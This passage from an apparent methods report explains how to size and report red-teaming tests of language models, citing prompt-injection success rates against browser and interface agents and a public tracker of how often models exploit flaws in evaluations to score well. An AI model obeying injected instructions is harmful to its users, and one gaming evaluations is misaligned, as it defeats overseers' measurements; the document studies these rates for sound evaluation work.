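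The source of rivals' numbers also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 generally takes its figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. Reusing published figures saves runs, but the prompts, judges and numbers of attempts behind them may differ from the evaluator's own.

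Anthropic evidently calculates uncertainty for at least some results. The same card describes one small difference in factual accuracy as within error bars, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slight fall in election integrity results as "within the margin of error". Both summaries describe other differences only in words, such as a harmless response rate that was "slightly lower".

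News reports can omit the denominators a card gives, or read too much into them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, and it applies only to attacks like those tested. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 had already had no successful attacks across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. With safeguards off and thinking on, attacks on it succeeded in 31.5% of attempts.

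A detailed card can therefore support very different headlines. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks failed every time in a constrained coding environment, while attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Quoting only one of these results is selective reporting, just as reporting only the best of eight attacks is.

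A reduced test can also overstate the differences in a ranking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a public tracker run by the security startup Gray Swan. The tracker's two most robust models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, have prompt injection rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Distinguishing those rates would take about 92,000 scenarios per model if each model were tested on different scenarios, or about 3,900 in the most favourable case if both were tested on the same ones.

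The tracker also measures how often models exploit flaws in an evaluation to get a high score. Across 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time and Grok 4.7 did so 50.9%. Even if each scenario counts as only one observation, that gap is more than four standard errors. The results can therefore distinguish these two models on those scenarios, but they don't settle the order of models with similar rates.

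### Matching the claim to the test

The sizes in this table come from the worked examples, so they change with the success rates and with how alike the models are.

| Claim | Design it needs | Example of the size | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability exists | One success that a person has read and the tester has reproduced | 1 prompt | How often attacks succeed |
| The success rate is below a bound | Independent prompts from the population of interest, with as many attempts as a real attacker would make | No successes in 59 prompts for a bound of 5%, or in 299 for 1% | Safety against other attacks |
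| One model is safer than another | The same prompts, attacks, attempts and judge for both, with a paired test | About 115 shared prompts for 20% against 10% | A difference under attacks left out of the test |
| An update has not made a model less safe | The same prompts before and after, with a margin set in advance | About 314 shared prompts for a margin of 5 points | That no single prompt became more dangerous |
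| One attack is the strongest of several | All attacks on the same prompts, a correction for the number of comparisons, then fresh prompts for the winner | 50 fresh prompts remove the selection bias but leave a wide interval | That it is the strongest on other models |
| An attack works on models generally | Many models from different developers, each treated as one observation | 10 models for an average within about 11 points, if rates vary by 15 | That it works on a particular untested model |

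Readers can check which of these claims a test supports only if the tester publishes enough detail. A draft NIST guide to automated benchmarks suggests considering the release of results for individual items as well as totals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for more, including how much each task's result varies between runs, and transcripts that let others check what an agent did. Kaur's reporting template adds the unit of analysis. For a reduced test, the most useful items are:

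- the number of successes and the number of trials behind every rate, with a statement of whether a trial is a prompt, an attempt or a whole campaign
- an interval for each rate and each difference, and the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect
- how the tester chose the prompts, attacks and comparison models, and which of these choices came after seeing results
- the number of comparisons made, including those that showed nothing
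- the result for each prompt, so that others can make paired comparisons later
- the judge's instructions and settings, and how often a human check agreed with its verdicts
- the runs left out, listed by model and attack, with separate counts for those the tester never planned, those that failed and those excluded afterwards, and the reason for each
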